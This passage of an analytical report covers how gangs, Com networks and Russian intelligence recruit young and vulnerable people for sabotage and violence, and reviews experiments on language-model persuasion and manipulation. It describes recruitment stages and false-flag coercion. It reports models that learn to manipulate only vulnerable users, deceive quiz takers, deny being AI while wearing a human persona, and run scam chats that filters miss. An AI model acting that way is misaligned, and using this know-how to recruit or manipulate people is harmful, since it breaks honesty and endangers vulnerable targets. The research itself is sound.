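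More senior suspects followed in August and September 2026, when police arrested five people whom they suspected of organising or recruiting for serious violence:

- the 21-year-old Swede in Sitges;
- a 28-year-old Dane in Tangier, wanted for allegedly instigating murders and kidnappings;
- a 21-year-old Swede in Tangier, suspected of a leading role in the Foxtrot network and wanted for instigating violence in Sweden and Norway;
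- a 31-year-old Swede in Agadir, wanted over two alleged preparations for murder;
- a man in his mid-twenties in Paris, suspected of recruiting attackers and of instigating preparations for murder.

Europol called at least four of them "High Value Targets", compared with six such arrests in the taskforce's whole first year. Europol gave the man in Paris that label because of his alleged recruiting, so it does not mean the same as "instigator", and these arrests cannot simply be added to the six instigators from 2025.

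Three of the five were in Morocco, which does not belong to the taskforce. The early figures may also have included few instigators because some lived where GRIMM's members could not make arrests themselves. Two of the alleged organisers are 21, only a few years older than many of the people they are accused of using.

### Com networks and payment in status

Gangs motivate recruits with money, but the Com networks rely largely on status. These groups go by several names, including the Com, 764 and No Lives Matter. RADIA (2025), in a brief from the University of Helsinki, calls them "violence-focused online communities" and cites warnings from Europol and Finland's National Bureau of Investigation. The groups manipulate children into hurting themselves and other people, so a member may be both a victim and a perpetrator. In July 2025 the FBI warned about one branch, "In Real Life Com" (Apostol,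 2025, *Europol Arrests Over 190 People, Disrupts Violence-as-a-Service Criminal Networks*).

In a Com network, a member gains rank by doing harm, filming it and posting the film, and the reaction to the film is the reward. The London arsonists also filmed their fires, but because a handler wanted proof before he paid.

A group can give status without spending money, and it can't run out of status to give. But status only motivates people who already care what the other members think. A gang can pay a boy who has never heard of it, whereas a Com network has to draw him in first. The network may also have no particular target. A member who needs to prove himself can choose whom to hurt, and a group that wants footage of violence may not care who the victim is.

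### The Institute for Strategic Dialogue study

In September 2026 the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a think tank that studies extremism, released a study by its analyst Steven Rai on money appearing in these groups. *Russian spies using crypto and Telegram to incite chaos across Europe* (Lyon, 2026) reports that Rai had seen offers of cryptocurrency for arson in Telegram chats apparently linked to Russia, and that he called payments within Com networks "completely new".

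ISD also found "multiple indicators suggesting possible Russian state-linked support" for parts of the network, and thought the organisers' methods resembled those Russia uses to recruit disposable agents. The phrase "Russian spies" in Lyon's headline is a much stronger claim.

The evidence that someone is offering money seems fairly good, because Rai saw the offers in a chat. But they do not show that anyone carried out the arson or got paid. "Completely new" may also be too strong, because Europol had already described children in Com networks committing violence on commission from other members, though it did not say whether they received money.

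The evidence for a Russian state role is weaker. As in the London arson case, similar methods are little proof of Russian involvement, and the targets are mixed evidence. The i Paper, a British newspaper that saw the study, found two clips from the United Kingdom in the groups. One shows somebody smashing a care worker's car, and the other shows what looks like the same person throwing a brick through the window of a house. It is hard to see what an intelligence service would gain from either, unless it wanted disorder of any kind.

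Lyon reports that a week after those incidents, police in Ukraine detained two boys, aged 11 and 15, who had allegedly been preparing an armed attack on their own school on Russian orders. The claim of Russian involvement comes from Ukraine's own security service, though Russia, which is at war with Ukraine, might well want such an attack. The timing alone does not connect the boys to the British clips.

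Rai had used similar reasoning in an earlier ISD report on the Base, a neo-Nazi group whose founder lives in St Petersburg. That report treated the group's use of Russian apps and its offers of cryptocurrency for sabotage as possible signs of state support, according to Raw Story's *Neo-Nazi group with US links may be backed by Russian intelligence*. Unexplained money is a sensible reason to investigate an extremist group, but the two reports are not independent confirmations, because the same analyst relied on the same kinds of signs in both.

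*A Russia-linked Telegram network is inciting terrorism and is behind hate crimes* (2025), by the British anti-extremism group HOPE not hate, traced two users who were especially active in spreading one network's messages to British chats. Both had also posted in Russian in pro-Putin groups, and one later offered to pay somebody in Sheffield or Rotherham for an unspecified task. The offer came well before the ISD study, which is another reason to doubt that such offers were completely new, although the network may not count as a Com network.

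Part of the collective that ISD studied says it is allied with Direct Action, a far-right group that Lyon describes as a Russian creation. Lyon also says that Direct Action organised the arson attack on Keir Starmer's house, but no court has found that it did.

Tell MAMA, a British organisation that monitors anti-Muslim hatred, suggested in December 2025 that Direct Action had links to pro-Russian hacking groups. It also cites a Financial Times investigation which found that El Money was based in Russia and had close ties to one such group, NoName057(16), which the US Department of Justice considers state-sponsored. If the Financial Times is right, a chain of contacts connects the London fires to the Russian state. The further link to the Com networks still depends on a group's own claim to be Direct Action's ally, and such groups have good reason to exaggerate their connections.

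In June 2026, Russian investigators offered a different explanation for some attacks. They said a 17-year-old from Dagestan, in southern Russia, had led a "terrorist community" that organised arson in the United States and Europe, according to Lenta.ru's *Сеть российского подростка организовала поджоги в США и Европе* (2026). The investigators have an obvious interest in blaming a teenager rather than their own government, but the explanation is not far-fetched, given how young most Com members are. A Russian-speaking organiser in Russia might be an intelligence officer, a criminal or a teenager.

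A Russian state role in parts of these networks is therefore plausible but unproven. Records linking payments to a known Russian handler would be much better evidence than further similarities in method.

### How gangs, Com networks and states differ

| | Gangs | Com networks | State services |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the instigator wants | To kill or frighten rivals | Notoriety, rank and violent footage | Sabotage, fear and deniability |
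| What the recruit gets | Mainly money, sometimes status or belonging | Mainly status, with some offers of cryptocurrency | Mainly money, often less than promised |
| Typical age | Often teenagers, some as young as 13 | Mostly 8 to 17 | Mid-thirties in Russia's European operations, with some teenagers |
| Control over the act | Usually a set target, sometimes with weapons and training | Often loose, with the member free to choose the victim | A handler sets the target and checks the result |

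*Russia's low-level agents*, a study of 145 people who carried out covert work for Russia in Europe between 2022 and 2025, found that they were mostly men in their mid-thirties. By June 2025, police in Europe had arrested at least 12 teenagers in cases linked to Russia, according to a Reuters count cited by The Moscow Times (2025), which also mentioned dozens more in Ukraine. Teenagers therefore seem to be a fairly small part of Russia's recruitment outside Ukraine. Findings about why children agree to shoot people for gangs may not apply to older men who agree to tasks such as photographing a railway for Russia.

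The same study found that Russia reused its agents quite often, so they are "disposable" more because Moscow loses little when they are arrested than because they work only briefly. Earl and Lavrynovych both received further tasks after their first fires. Unlike a gang that hires a new child for each shooting, a handler who reuses someone learns whether that person follows instructions.

A state that paid Com members would give up some of that control. It would gain access to young people who already admire violence and have practised filming it, and it might not need to pay them much. But those members would also be performing for their friends, so a handler who asked for a warehouse fire might get an attack on a person instead if that impressed the group more.

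## Who is recruited, and how they are found and led on

### The people who agreed

Much of what researchers know about Russia's recruits comes from ICCT and GLOBSEC. Their first report covered 131 people, at least 35 of whom had criminal pasts, according to DW. The updated dataset covers 172 people, and 44 of them, still about a quarter, had criminal records for offences ranging from petty crime to murder.

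ICCT sorts the 172 into five types:

- Settled members of a diaspora are the largest type. Most are Ukrainians, many of them refugees, and they tend to be in their thirties to fifties and short of money.
- Criminals, hooligans and "subversives" include the 44 people with a record, 12 hooligans and 10 people with far-right links.
- Youngsters include 11 people under 18, the youngest of them 16, and another 14 aged 18 to 21.
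- Believers are the 26 people with a clear pro-Kremlin stance.
- Travellers, around half of the total, do not live in the country they attack. They arrive for the job and leave straight afterwards.

The types overlap, so adding up the numbers would count some people twice. Dylan Earl, for example, was a drug dealer and, in ICCT's view, also a believer. According to UNITED24 Media, 93% of the recruits in the first report were men, aged 16 to 59. The women often had partners who already worked for Russia.

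RUSI, a London defence think tank, helped bring police, researchers and journalists together in Warsaw in November 2025 to discuss sabotage cases. Its paper *Responding to Russian Sabotage Financing* summarises what they said without naming them. Some security services had expected recruits to be Russian speakers and migrants from former Soviet states. They found such people, but also minors whom recruiters had approached through gaming platforms, and older people with Soviet military backgrounds. One Soviet Navy veteran in his sixties became a courier in the Baltic states, and investigators later found him with materials connected to an organised-crime killing. The paper gives no count of older recruits, so his case may be unusual.

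RUSI also cites a former Polish intelligence officer's estimate that money is the main motive in about 95% of recruitment cases in Poland. This is one person's estimate, but ICCT also considers money the most important motive. Most of the believers accepted payment too. They often got several thousand euros, perhaps because they were willing to carry out more ambitious attacks, while most travellers got a few hundred.

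About 90% of the recruits in the dataset acted with at least one other person, and friends recruited many of the young people. Refugees from Russian-occupied parts of Ukraine often heard from someone they had known before the war who had stayed behind and now worked for the GRU. An AI agent writing to strangers would have no such prior relationship to rely on.

### People missing from the files

Nearly everyone in these datasets is there because investigators identified them, and investigators find careless people more easily than careful ones. Suppose Russia hires 100 careful recruits and 100 careless ones, and police catch 20 of the careful recruits and 80 of the careless ones. Four-fifths of the people in the data will be careless, and a researcher who has only that data may wrongly conclude that most of Russia's recruits are careless.

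The Moscow Times' opinion article *Dismissing Russian Agents as ‘Disposable’ Misses How Espionage Works* (2026) argues that focusing on the agents who get caught leads people to overlook others who remain undetected and are moving on to harder tasks. It points out that Soviet services also recruited untrained people and gave them simple jobs in the hope that some would develop. One Japanese prisoner of war, Masaji Shii, went home after his recruitment, got a job as a linguist with US Army counterintelligence and became a damaging agent.

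The argument is hard to test because undetected agents leave no data. But some known agents did stay active for a while. Schuurman (2026), in *Mapping Russia’s covert low-level agent networks in Europe*, found that more than a third of the 145 people in *Russia’s low-level agents* took part in several operations, and more than a quarter worked in several countries. The real shares may be higher if skilled agents are also better at avoiding detection.

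### From a first message to a fire

Recruitment for Russia often follows the same few stages, although many cases skip one or more of them.

Recruitment begins with a direct approach or an open advertisement in a job chat or pro-Russian channel. Recruiters also watch pro-Kremlin channels for candidates, and a single "like" can attract their attention, according to *Putin's secret terror in Germany* (Urbancik, 2025). In *Students recruited via Telegram, amateur saboteurs and hitmen* (Sahuquillo, 2026), Jan Pad'ourek, a former deputy head of Czech foreign intelligence, says recruiters contact people with personal or social difficulties, as well as known criminals, and offer them well-paid work.

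The first task is often small and may look harmless. In September 2026 Denmark's security service warned that Russia was approaching Danes through social media and gaming platforms, and that photographing a building could lead to something worse. In *European Security Special Live Q&A*, Kaarsbo (2026), a former colleague of the official who gave the warning, calls this standard procedure for Russian intelligence.

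Then the tasks get more serious and the pay rises. ICCT often found this pattern among the perpetrators it studied, and Roman Lavrynovych's move from posters to arson in London fits it. In the last stage, the handler applies pressure. Someone who has already broken the law for a handler has reason to fear exposure, and the handler can use that fear when money is no longer enough. The evidence for this stage is weaker than for the others because much of it comes from defendants, who have an interest in saying they were forced.

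The small steps might work for either of two reasons. They may change people, so that someone who has taken photographs and put up posters comes to see setting a fire as just the next job. Or they may only filter people. If a hundred recruits take photographs and five later agree to burn something, those five may have been willing from the start, and the handler only learned from the task who follows instructions. Arrest records can't distinguish between the two explanations because they leave out the other ninety-five.

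An AI handler that held more conversations would find more people who were already willing, until none were left. If the steps change people rather than only filter them, it would also make others willing.

### Handlers who pose as the recruit's own side

In false-flag recruitment, the handler pretends to work for someone else. In Ukraine, Russian handlers pose as officers of the recruit's own security service, the SBU (also known as the SSU). According to the Security Service of Ukraine's *SSU warns* (2026), the victim gets a call or message from a supposed officer, and often a forged summons for questioning over an invented offence. The impostor then offers to have the case dropped if the victim carries out tasks ranging from watching a person or moving a parcel to arson and bomb-making.

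With this method, the pressure starts before the victim has done anything wrong. Someone who would never take Russian money might still obey what looks like an order from the Ukrainian state, or do almost anything to avoid prison. Profiles of people who wanted quick cash are therefore of little help in identifying who is vulnerable to it.

The SBU and the National Police reported dozens of such attempts in 2026. *Russian Operatives Pose as Ukrainian Authorities to Blackmail Locals Into Espionage* (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026) covered the warning in July. According to *Russia is stepping up fake Ukrainian government pages as bait* (Zoria, 2026), the SBU added in September that Russia was making more of these pages, which collect data on their subscribers.

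These are again the SBU's own claims. It says some callers just demand money to close the case, and those callers may be ordinary fraudsters. But the method does not depend on Ukrainian conditions. ICCT reports that after one arson attempt failed, Russian handlers offered a bounty in a white supremacist chat and falsely claimed that people of colour lived in the house.

Other handlers present the task as a game. In December 2024 the SBU stopped two friends, aged 15 and 16, who were photographing air defence positions in Kharkiv. According to the SBU, they thought they were competing for prize money in a "quest", a kind of scavenger hunt popular with Ukrainian teenagers. The Irish Times reports that their handler sent them locations and they sent back photos, videos and short descriptions. If the SBU's account is right, the two were unwitting proxies.

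Most recruits in Ukraine knew what they were doing, according to the same SBU spokesman. About a quarter of those the SBU had arrested by mid-2025 were minors, compared with 6% in the ICCT and GLOBSEC dataset for the rest of Europe.

### Reporters who answered the advertisements

Journalists have seen the early stages of recruitment by posing as recruits. In July 2024, reporters from OCCRP and four other newsrooms wrote to Privet Bot, one of the two accounts that had been in touch with Dylan Earl. They invented a 26-year-old Estonian who needed extra income and gave him a social media profile and a fake identity document. After some automatic menus, a person seemed to take over. In a brief exchange, the recruiter asked about the Estonian's military experience and offered him money for spying, arson and murder, expecting him to suggest the targets. The reporters then ended the conversation.

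OCCRP's *‘Make a Molotov Cocktail’* (2024) noted that nobody had linked the account to a specific act of sabotage. Earl's sentencing has since linked it to one, so the conversation is now more valuable as evidence. The conversation also shows that the account was still recruiting three months after police arrested Earl. Officials from five security agencies read the transcript, and four of them said it closely resembled real cases.

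Privet Bot gave recruits no harmless first task. The operator of a second bot, which pro-war channels advertised as a way to report on military sites, was more patient. A journalist from Novaya Gazeta Europe posed as a resident of Europe willing to help and got an answer within half an hour. The operator wanted photographs of military equipment, maps, guidebooks and SIM cards. When the journalist asked whether the information was for sabotage, he replied that they should start small. Meduza's *‘We need eyes and ears’* reports that the operator claimed to speak for Russia's Airborne Forces. An official at Crimea's military enlistment office confirmed this, but she was not an independent source because she had been promoting the bot herself.

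The third investigation is some evidence against the view that nearly all recruits are motivated by money. In August 2025 a video calling on Russians abroad to defend their homeland spread on Telegram, with a link to a bot. *The Russian Neo-Nazi Behind A Shadowy GRU Recruitment Campaign*, by the US-funded broadcaster RFE/RL, traced both to a GRU-affiliated unit. An RFE/RL reporter posed as a resident of Riga, and an operator asked him to find and photograph Ukrainian fuel trucks. When he asked about payment, the operator swore at him and ended the conversation. This was a single chat and the operator may have been in a bad mood, but some recruiters apparently look for loyalty and turn away people who want to be paid. If so, the share of recruits with a financial motive depends partly on which recruiters investigators have found.

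The largest investigation came in July 2026 from Vot Tak, a Russian-language outlet based in Poland. Its journalists answered vague job advertisements and posed as residents of Lithuania, Poland, Latvia and the Czech Republic. Once the conversation became private, the recruiters told them the work was illegal and sent price lists, according to Lrytas' *Perspėja* (2026). They offered $1,500 to burn a NATO vehicle and $3,000 to attack the office of a Ukrainian organisation. In November, Ukrainian military intelligence gave the same range of $1,500 to $3,000, according to UNN's *россия вербует агентов в ЕС через Telegram, WhatsApp и Discord* (2026), but it may have been repeating Vot Tak's figures.

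Vot Tak also monitored job chats and counted more than 20 million advertisements with concealed offers of sabotage between January and June 2026. About 10,000 identical ones appeared on one day in May. These figures indicate the scale of the recruitment effort, but not how many people read the advertisements or replied. They may also be too high, because a vague offer of easy work could equally come from a drug dealer or a fraudster, and Vot Tak can't have written to the people behind every advertisement.

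Court records are firmer evidence. Vot Tak found 47 Ukrainian verdicts from 2026 for sabotage or terrorism, 33 of which mentioned recruitment through Telegram, according to The Insider's *Telegram recruiters seek saboteurs in EU countries*. The investigation also mentions that a Czech drone factory burned a month after a recruiter asked one of the journalists about buying igniters. This is worth following up, but the timing alone does not show that the two are connected.

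Because the reporters in all four investigations only pretended to be willing, they could find out what recruiters ask for but not how often real people say yes. Indrek Kannik, who directs an Estonian defence think tank, told OCCRP that the success rate was very low and called the method "trash fishing". He added that it costs almost nothing.

### Common traits and predictive traits

A trait predicts whether someone will agree to be recruited only if people with it agree more often than people without it. Checking this requires records of people who refused, which police files seldom contain, though about 50 Ukrainian minors had reported attempts to bribe them by the end of May 2025.

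The files can mislead about which nationalities are most willing to be recruited, because they also reflect whom handlers contact. Schuurman found that Ukrainians, Russians, Moldovans and Bulgarians were heavily overrepresented among Russia's agents. But if a handler writes to 900 Ukrainians and 100 Poles, and one in a hundred of each agrees, nine of the ten recruits will be Ukrainian even though the two groups are equally willing. Something like this may well be happening, since Russian handlers can write to many Ukrainians in Russian, and the Warsaw participants thought that Moscow also wanted Ukrainian culprits to turn Europeans against refugees.

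The evidence on debt and unemployment has a similar problem. The Moscow Times reported that former Wagner recruiters have instructions to look for financially vulnerable people, so poor people would be common among recruits even if they were no more likely than others to agree. Needing money probably does make people more willing, because most handlers offer money, but the available data can't show how much more.

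A criminal record is somewhat better evidence of willingness than debt, which shows only that someone needs money. Someone who has already committed burglary has shown that he will break the law for it. But handlers also seek out criminals, and some recruit them in prison, so the 26% again reflects both how willing these people are and how often they are approached.

Research on other kinds of recruitment helps a little. CNA's *Quantity Has a Quality All of Its Own* (2025) compares Russia's methods with Islamist terrorist recruitment, since both use encrypted channels to reach vulnerable people and offer them money or a cause. Scholars of radicalisation have long struggled with the fact that huge numbers of people who never hurt anyone share the grievances common among terrorists. Money mules may be a closer comparison for recruits who care little about the cause. They let criminals move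 stolen money through their bank accounts, sometimes after answering a job advertisement and sometimes without understanding what they are doing. Grooming, in which an adult slowly wins a child's trust in order to exploit it, is more similar to recruitment in the Com networks than to offering set payments for arson.

### How a common trait picks out almost nobody

Even a trait that predicts agreement may be nearly useless for finding the people who would agree, because they are so rare. Consider a hypothetical country of 10 million adults, 200 of whom would commit arson for a stranger. If those 200 resemble the recruits in the ICCT and GLOBSEC data, 93% are men and 26% have a criminal record. In this example, half of all adults are men and a tenth have a record.

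| Whom the police look at | Adults in the group | Willing adults in the group | Share who are willing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 10,000,000 | 200 | 1 in 50,000 |
| Men | 5,000,000 | 186 | About 1 in 27,000 |
| People with a criminal record | 1,000,000 | 52 | About 1 in 19,000 |
| People flagged by a very good test | About 100,000 | 180 | About 1 in 560 |

Almost all of the 200 willing people are men, but a randomly chosen man is almost certainly not one of them. A criminal record predicts willingness better than being male does. People with a record are 2.6 times as likely to be willing as the average adult, but police who looked only at them would miss three-quarters of the 200.

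The test in the last row is hypothetical and far better than any that exists. It catches 90% of the willing people and wrongly flags only 1% of everyone else. But everyone else is nearly 10 million people, so the test flags about 100,000 innocent people along with the 180 willing ones.

The figure of 200 is a guess, and the real number could be much higher, because most people have never received such an offer. Even if 20,000 adults were willing, that would be about one in 190 people with a criminal record, so police who suspected everyone with a record would be wrong more than 99% of the time.

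Recruiters face the same odds as police, but wrong guesses hurt them much less. Police who suspect the wrong person lose hours of work and intrude on an innocent person's privacy, while someone who sees a recruiter's advertisement by mistake just scrolls past. The recruiter also doesn't need to guess who is willing, because some willing people will reply. If all 200 willing people answered an advertisement, along with 4,800 who were curious, confused or hoping for honest work, one in 25 replies would come from someone willing to set a fire. A reply would then be a far better sign of willingness than anything in the table, and the recruiter would get it without knowing the person's age, debts or criminal record.

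## What experiments show about language models persuading and selecting people

After a stranger replies to a recruiter, someone still has to persuade them to do the job. Researchers can't ethically test whether a language model could do this for a real arson, but they have tested three of the abilities it would need: changing what people believe, winning their trust over several days, and getting them to act.

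Most experiments measure only changes in belief, which recruiters probably need least. Roman Lavrynovych followed instructions to set fires in London because he wanted money and believed that a stranger, "El Money", would pay him, not because El Money had changed his opinions. Experiments on trust and action are therefore more relevant, but there are fewer of them.

### Changing beliefs

The largest experiments are about politics. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 adults in the UK discussed a political issue with one of 19 language models. They rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after a chat of about nine minutes. Compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation, models told simply to be as persuasive as possible moved opinion by 8.3 points, and models told to use facts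 and evidence moved it by 10.6.

A month after talking to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, participants still showed between 36% and 42% of the original persuasive effect. Extra training for persuasion raised the effect of a small, freely downloadable model from about 6 points to 9, which matched one version of GPT-4o. A gang that wanted a persuasive model would therefore not need one from a leading company.

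These participants lost nothing by changing their minds. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), 888 people took a quiz of ten two-option questions and earned money for correct answers, which gave them a reason to resist persuasion. Some worked alone, while the rest chatted with either a human partner, who earned a bonus for persuading them, or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The partner argued for the right answer on some questions and for the wrong one on others.

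Quiz takers went along with Claude 46% of the time when it argued for the wrong answer, and with human persuaders 35% of the time. People working alone also got about 30% of the questions wrong, so the 46% overstates Claude's effect. Claude's deception lowered accuracy by about 15 percentage points, and the humans' deception by about 8.

Claude's lead over the humans also shrank during the quiz. It started at about 13 points and fell by roughly a point with each further question. Quiz takers who had confidently rejected one of Claude's wrong answers followed its advice less often afterwards, which didn't happen with human partners. This could be a problem for an AI handler, which has to keep a recruit's trust through several tasks and often through broken promises about pay. A second model, DeepSeek v3, was better than the humans at deceiving people but not significantly more persuasive overall.

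The humans in that quiz were ordinary online workers. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested newer models against experts, including 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The models still moved opinion 4.6 points further than the debaters did.

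The models seem to have been more persuasive mainly because they wrote more. They wrote 294 words per reply in less than a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the models to the debaters' length and speed, the models did no better than debaters who had returned after extra coaching. An AI handler that had to pass for a human would face the same limits and lose most of this advantage. But it would still be about as persuasive as a champion debater, and it could hold thousands of conversations at once.

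Participants were also bad at noticing false claims. Their sense that a partner had lied was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate. These claims were about politics, whereas a recruit can check a promise of payment by waiting for the money, but may have done the job by then.

When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect. This decline matters a lot for an election campaign, but less for a handler who needs someone to stay willing only until the next night.

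*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) pooled earlier studies, some of which found language models more persuasive than humans and others the reverse. Context explained much of the difference, so a result about politics may not apply to a job offer from a stranger.

### What personal information adds

The evidence for the common fear that a model could use someone's personal data to find the argument that would persuade them is weaker than it first looked.

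In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 participants hold short online debates with either another person or GPT-4. Some opponents were given the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. GPT-4 with this information had 81% higher odds than a human opponent without it of getting the participant to agree more with its side. GPT-4 without the information had 22% higher odds than the same human opponents, a difference that could be due to chance.

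The paper originally concluded that GPT-4 was also more persuasive with personal information than without it. In September 2026, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues corrected a calculation error, and the difference was no longer statistically significant (P = 0.07 instead of 0.04). They say in their *Author Correction* (2026) that they cannot conclusively establish an extra benefit from personalisation. Their estimate is very imprecise, consistent with anything from slightly lower odds of persuasion to more than double the odds.

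The 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues had about 85 times as many participants, so their estimate is much more precise. Personalisation added 0.43 points on the 100-point scale, and none of the three methods they tried added more than one point. The earlier *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* found no advantage for GPT-4 messages tailored to the reader. The quiz by Liu and colleagues did not test personalisation.

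These results are about tailoring arguments. A recruiter can also use personal information to decide what to offer someone, such as medical treatment for his father. A model that could draw out such a need in conversation might gain far more from it than from knowing the person's age and how he votes, but none of these experiments measured that.

### Winning trust over a week

The experiment closest to a handler's work is about romance-baiting scams, in which a fraudster befriends someone online over weeks or months and then pushes them into a fake investment. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, tested whether an AI agent could do the befriending.

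Thirty-two volunteers, mainly from one university's community and its networks, started the main study. They agreed to exchange WhatsApp messages with two strangers for at least 15 minutes a day each over a week. One stranger was a person who had six hours of training and took part as part of their job. The other was an AI agent, built mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, that pretended to be human. Both followed a seven-day plan based on real scammers' playbooks. Ten volunteers withdrew, leaving 22.

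On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The agent persuaded 46% of the volunteers (ten people) and the human persuaded 18% (four). This is weak evidence because the sample is so small. The difference would be significant at the 5% level in a standard test for paired results only if all four people who installed the human's app had also installed the agent's. The human also recommended a different app from the agent, a puzzle app rather than a productivity app, and some volunteers may have found one more appealing.

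The evidence on trust is better. Volunteers gave the agent a significantly higher overall trust score than the human partner (p = 0.007) and sent it between 70% and 80% of their messages. One called it "a very good listener", and another said its company was almost addictive. The agent wrote short messages and did not reply instantly, so it can't have won them over by presenting many facts, as the models did in the political experiments. It probably helped that the agent was always available, while the human partner was doing a job.

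Some volunteers briefly suspected that the agent was an AI, but nearly all who voiced doubts decided it was human. After the researchers revealed that one partner was an AI, 20 of the 22 correctly identified it. They may have noticed the signs earlier without acting on them, or the signs may have become obvious only in hindsight.

A human scammer with months of practice might have done better than the trained partner. The volunteers had also agreed to keep chatting for a week, whereas a real recruit can stop replying after the first message. The study therefore provides little evidence about whether an agent could hold a stranger's interest at the start, when recruiters probably lose most people.

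### Getting people to act

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, ran two experiments with 14,779 UK adults in which models tried to get participants to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. After conversations of about seven minutes, these participants were more likely to sign than people who had chatted with an AI about something neutral, by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 points in the second.

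The versions of the AI that changed the most minds were not the ones that collected the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and conversation type in the first experiment, and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies in the second. Neither was significant. A model's success in a debate may therefore be a very poor predictor of how well it would get someone to do something.

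The models influenced signing mostly among people who already supported the cause. If recruitment works similarly, an AI recruiter would mainly succeed with people who were already leaning towards the act, such as the young people Europol describes as looking for violent assignments.

The first experiment also gave participants a more tedious task, clicking on a screen up to 100 times to raise money for the organisation behind the petition. Those who had spoken to the persuasive AI made only 2.3 more clicks on average, and that difference was no longer significant when the researchers left out one of the eight petitions. Persuading people to do even a little tedious work may be harder than persuading them to sign a petition, which takes a moment.

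The researchers who tested the debaters also compared Claude Opus 4.6 with 18 professional canvassers from a company that had raised money for the charity Save the Children. Participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a neutral conversation, the model raised the average donation by about 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by about 7 pence. But the share of people who gave anything was only 6 percentage points higher with the model than with the canvassers. Much of the model's advantage therefore came from larger gifts, whereas recruiting someone to commit arson depends on getting them to agree at all. When the researchers offered a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later, neither the model's nor the canvassers' effect was detectable.

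*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) reports similar results for shopping. When a chatbot only listed sponsored products first, 26.8% of participants chose one. When it actively promoted them, 55.5% did, even though the products were labeled "Sponsored" and participants knew that some would be promoted. The figure fell to 40.7% when the chatbot was told to hide its intent. Concealment seems to have made the chatbot less persuasive, and it could also make a handler less persuasive when lying about who wants the job done.

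### A laboratory test of harmful manipulation

Google DeepMind has tested its own model, Gemini 3 Pro, for manipulation, which it defines as influence that bypasses or weakens a person's ability to reason. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine studies with 10,101 participants in the UK, the United States and India. Participants made choices about public policy, investments or food supplements. About a third read a set of information cards, and the others talked to the model, which had a hidden goal. For one group of those who talked to it, the model had explicit instructions to use manipulative techniques, such as appeals to fear or guilt. For the other group, it had only the goal and an instruction not to deceive.

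In the policy conversations, the model used at least one manipulative technique in 30.3% of its replies when told to do so and in 8.8% otherwise. But the extra manipulation usually made no significant difference to what participants believed or did. Appeals to fear and guilt were correlated with less change, but this does not prove that they backfire, because the model may have used them when a conversation was already going badly.

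The model increased participants' willingness to give up money only in the investment study, where they could stake a small bonus on their chosen strategy in the hope of a profit. It did not significantly increase donations to a political cause or payments for a trial of a supplement. Participants may have been more open to persuasion when they expected the money back. If so, this would suit recruiters who promise quick cash better than those who appeal to a cause, but this is a guess based on one comparison between quite different tasks.

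Results also differed between countries. The difference was significant in 22 of 24 comparisons between India and one of the two Western countries. British volunteers may therefore be a poor guide to how a Ukrainian refugee in Poland or a teenager in Sweden would respond. The political experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues included only adults, whereas gangs have made offers to children as young as 13.

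### Finding the vulnerable

A recruiter also has to decide which people are worth more of its time. The best-known evidence that a language model can learn something like this without being asked to is *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024), in which models were trained on ratings from simulated users. Even when only 2% of those users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while treating the others properly.

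The model is trained by reinforcement learning. It writes a reply, the user rates it, and training makes highly rated replies more likely in similar conversations. Most users give manipulative replies a low rating, so the model learns to avoid them in most conversations. But vulnerable users rate them highly, and if those users also write differently from the others, the model can learn to give manipulative replies to people who write that way, without any label identifying them as vulnerable.

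A made-up example shows why the model ends up treating the two groups differently. Suppose 2% of users are vulnerable. Everyone rates an honest reply 70 out of 100. Vulnerable users rate a manipulative reply 90, and the others rate it 10.

| What the model does | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Replies honestly to everyone | 70.0 |
| Manipulates everyone | 11.6 |
| Manipulates only the vulnerable users | 70.4 |

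The model gets the highest rating by manipulating only the vulnerable users, so training pushes it to do this. Its average rating is only slightly higher than it would be if it were honest with everyone, which makes the manipulation hard to notice from the average. A tester who tried the model with 50 randomly chosen users would have about a one-in-three chance of meeting no vulnerable users.

The users in this research were simulated, and real people may not give such clear signals. Williams and Carroll also tried adding more safety training and using a second model to filter out problematic replies during training. These measures helped in some settings but backfired in others, sometimes leading to subtler manipulation. In 2026, Akbulut and colleagues still listed the exploitation of vulnerable groups through highly personalised techniques as a subject for future work.

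A recruiter would struggle to train a model in this way on real attacks, because the method needs far more examples than there are attacks. More realistically, an existing model could read the replies to an advertisement and judge which people sound willing. Human recruiters already do this, but a model could read many more replies. None of the experiments described here tested how accurate its judgements would be.

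### Whether the models refuse

Almost all of these experiments gave models harmless tasks that they had little reason to refuse, unlike a request to talk somebody into violence. Akbulut and colleagues mention PersuSafety, a test of whether models reject unethical persuasion tasks and whether outside pressure changes their behaviour.

Such a test can measure refusals only when the model can detect that the task is unethical. A handler's early messages may be friendly small talk, and a model that would refuse to arrange an arson might still befriend someone. In the fraud study, Gressel and colleagues gave three models a human persona and asked each one in plain language whether it was AI, using five questions, 20 times each. No model disclosed that it was. They also ran three commercial content filters on simulated romance-baiting conversations, and none detected the scam, because the messages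 looked like ordinary friendliness.

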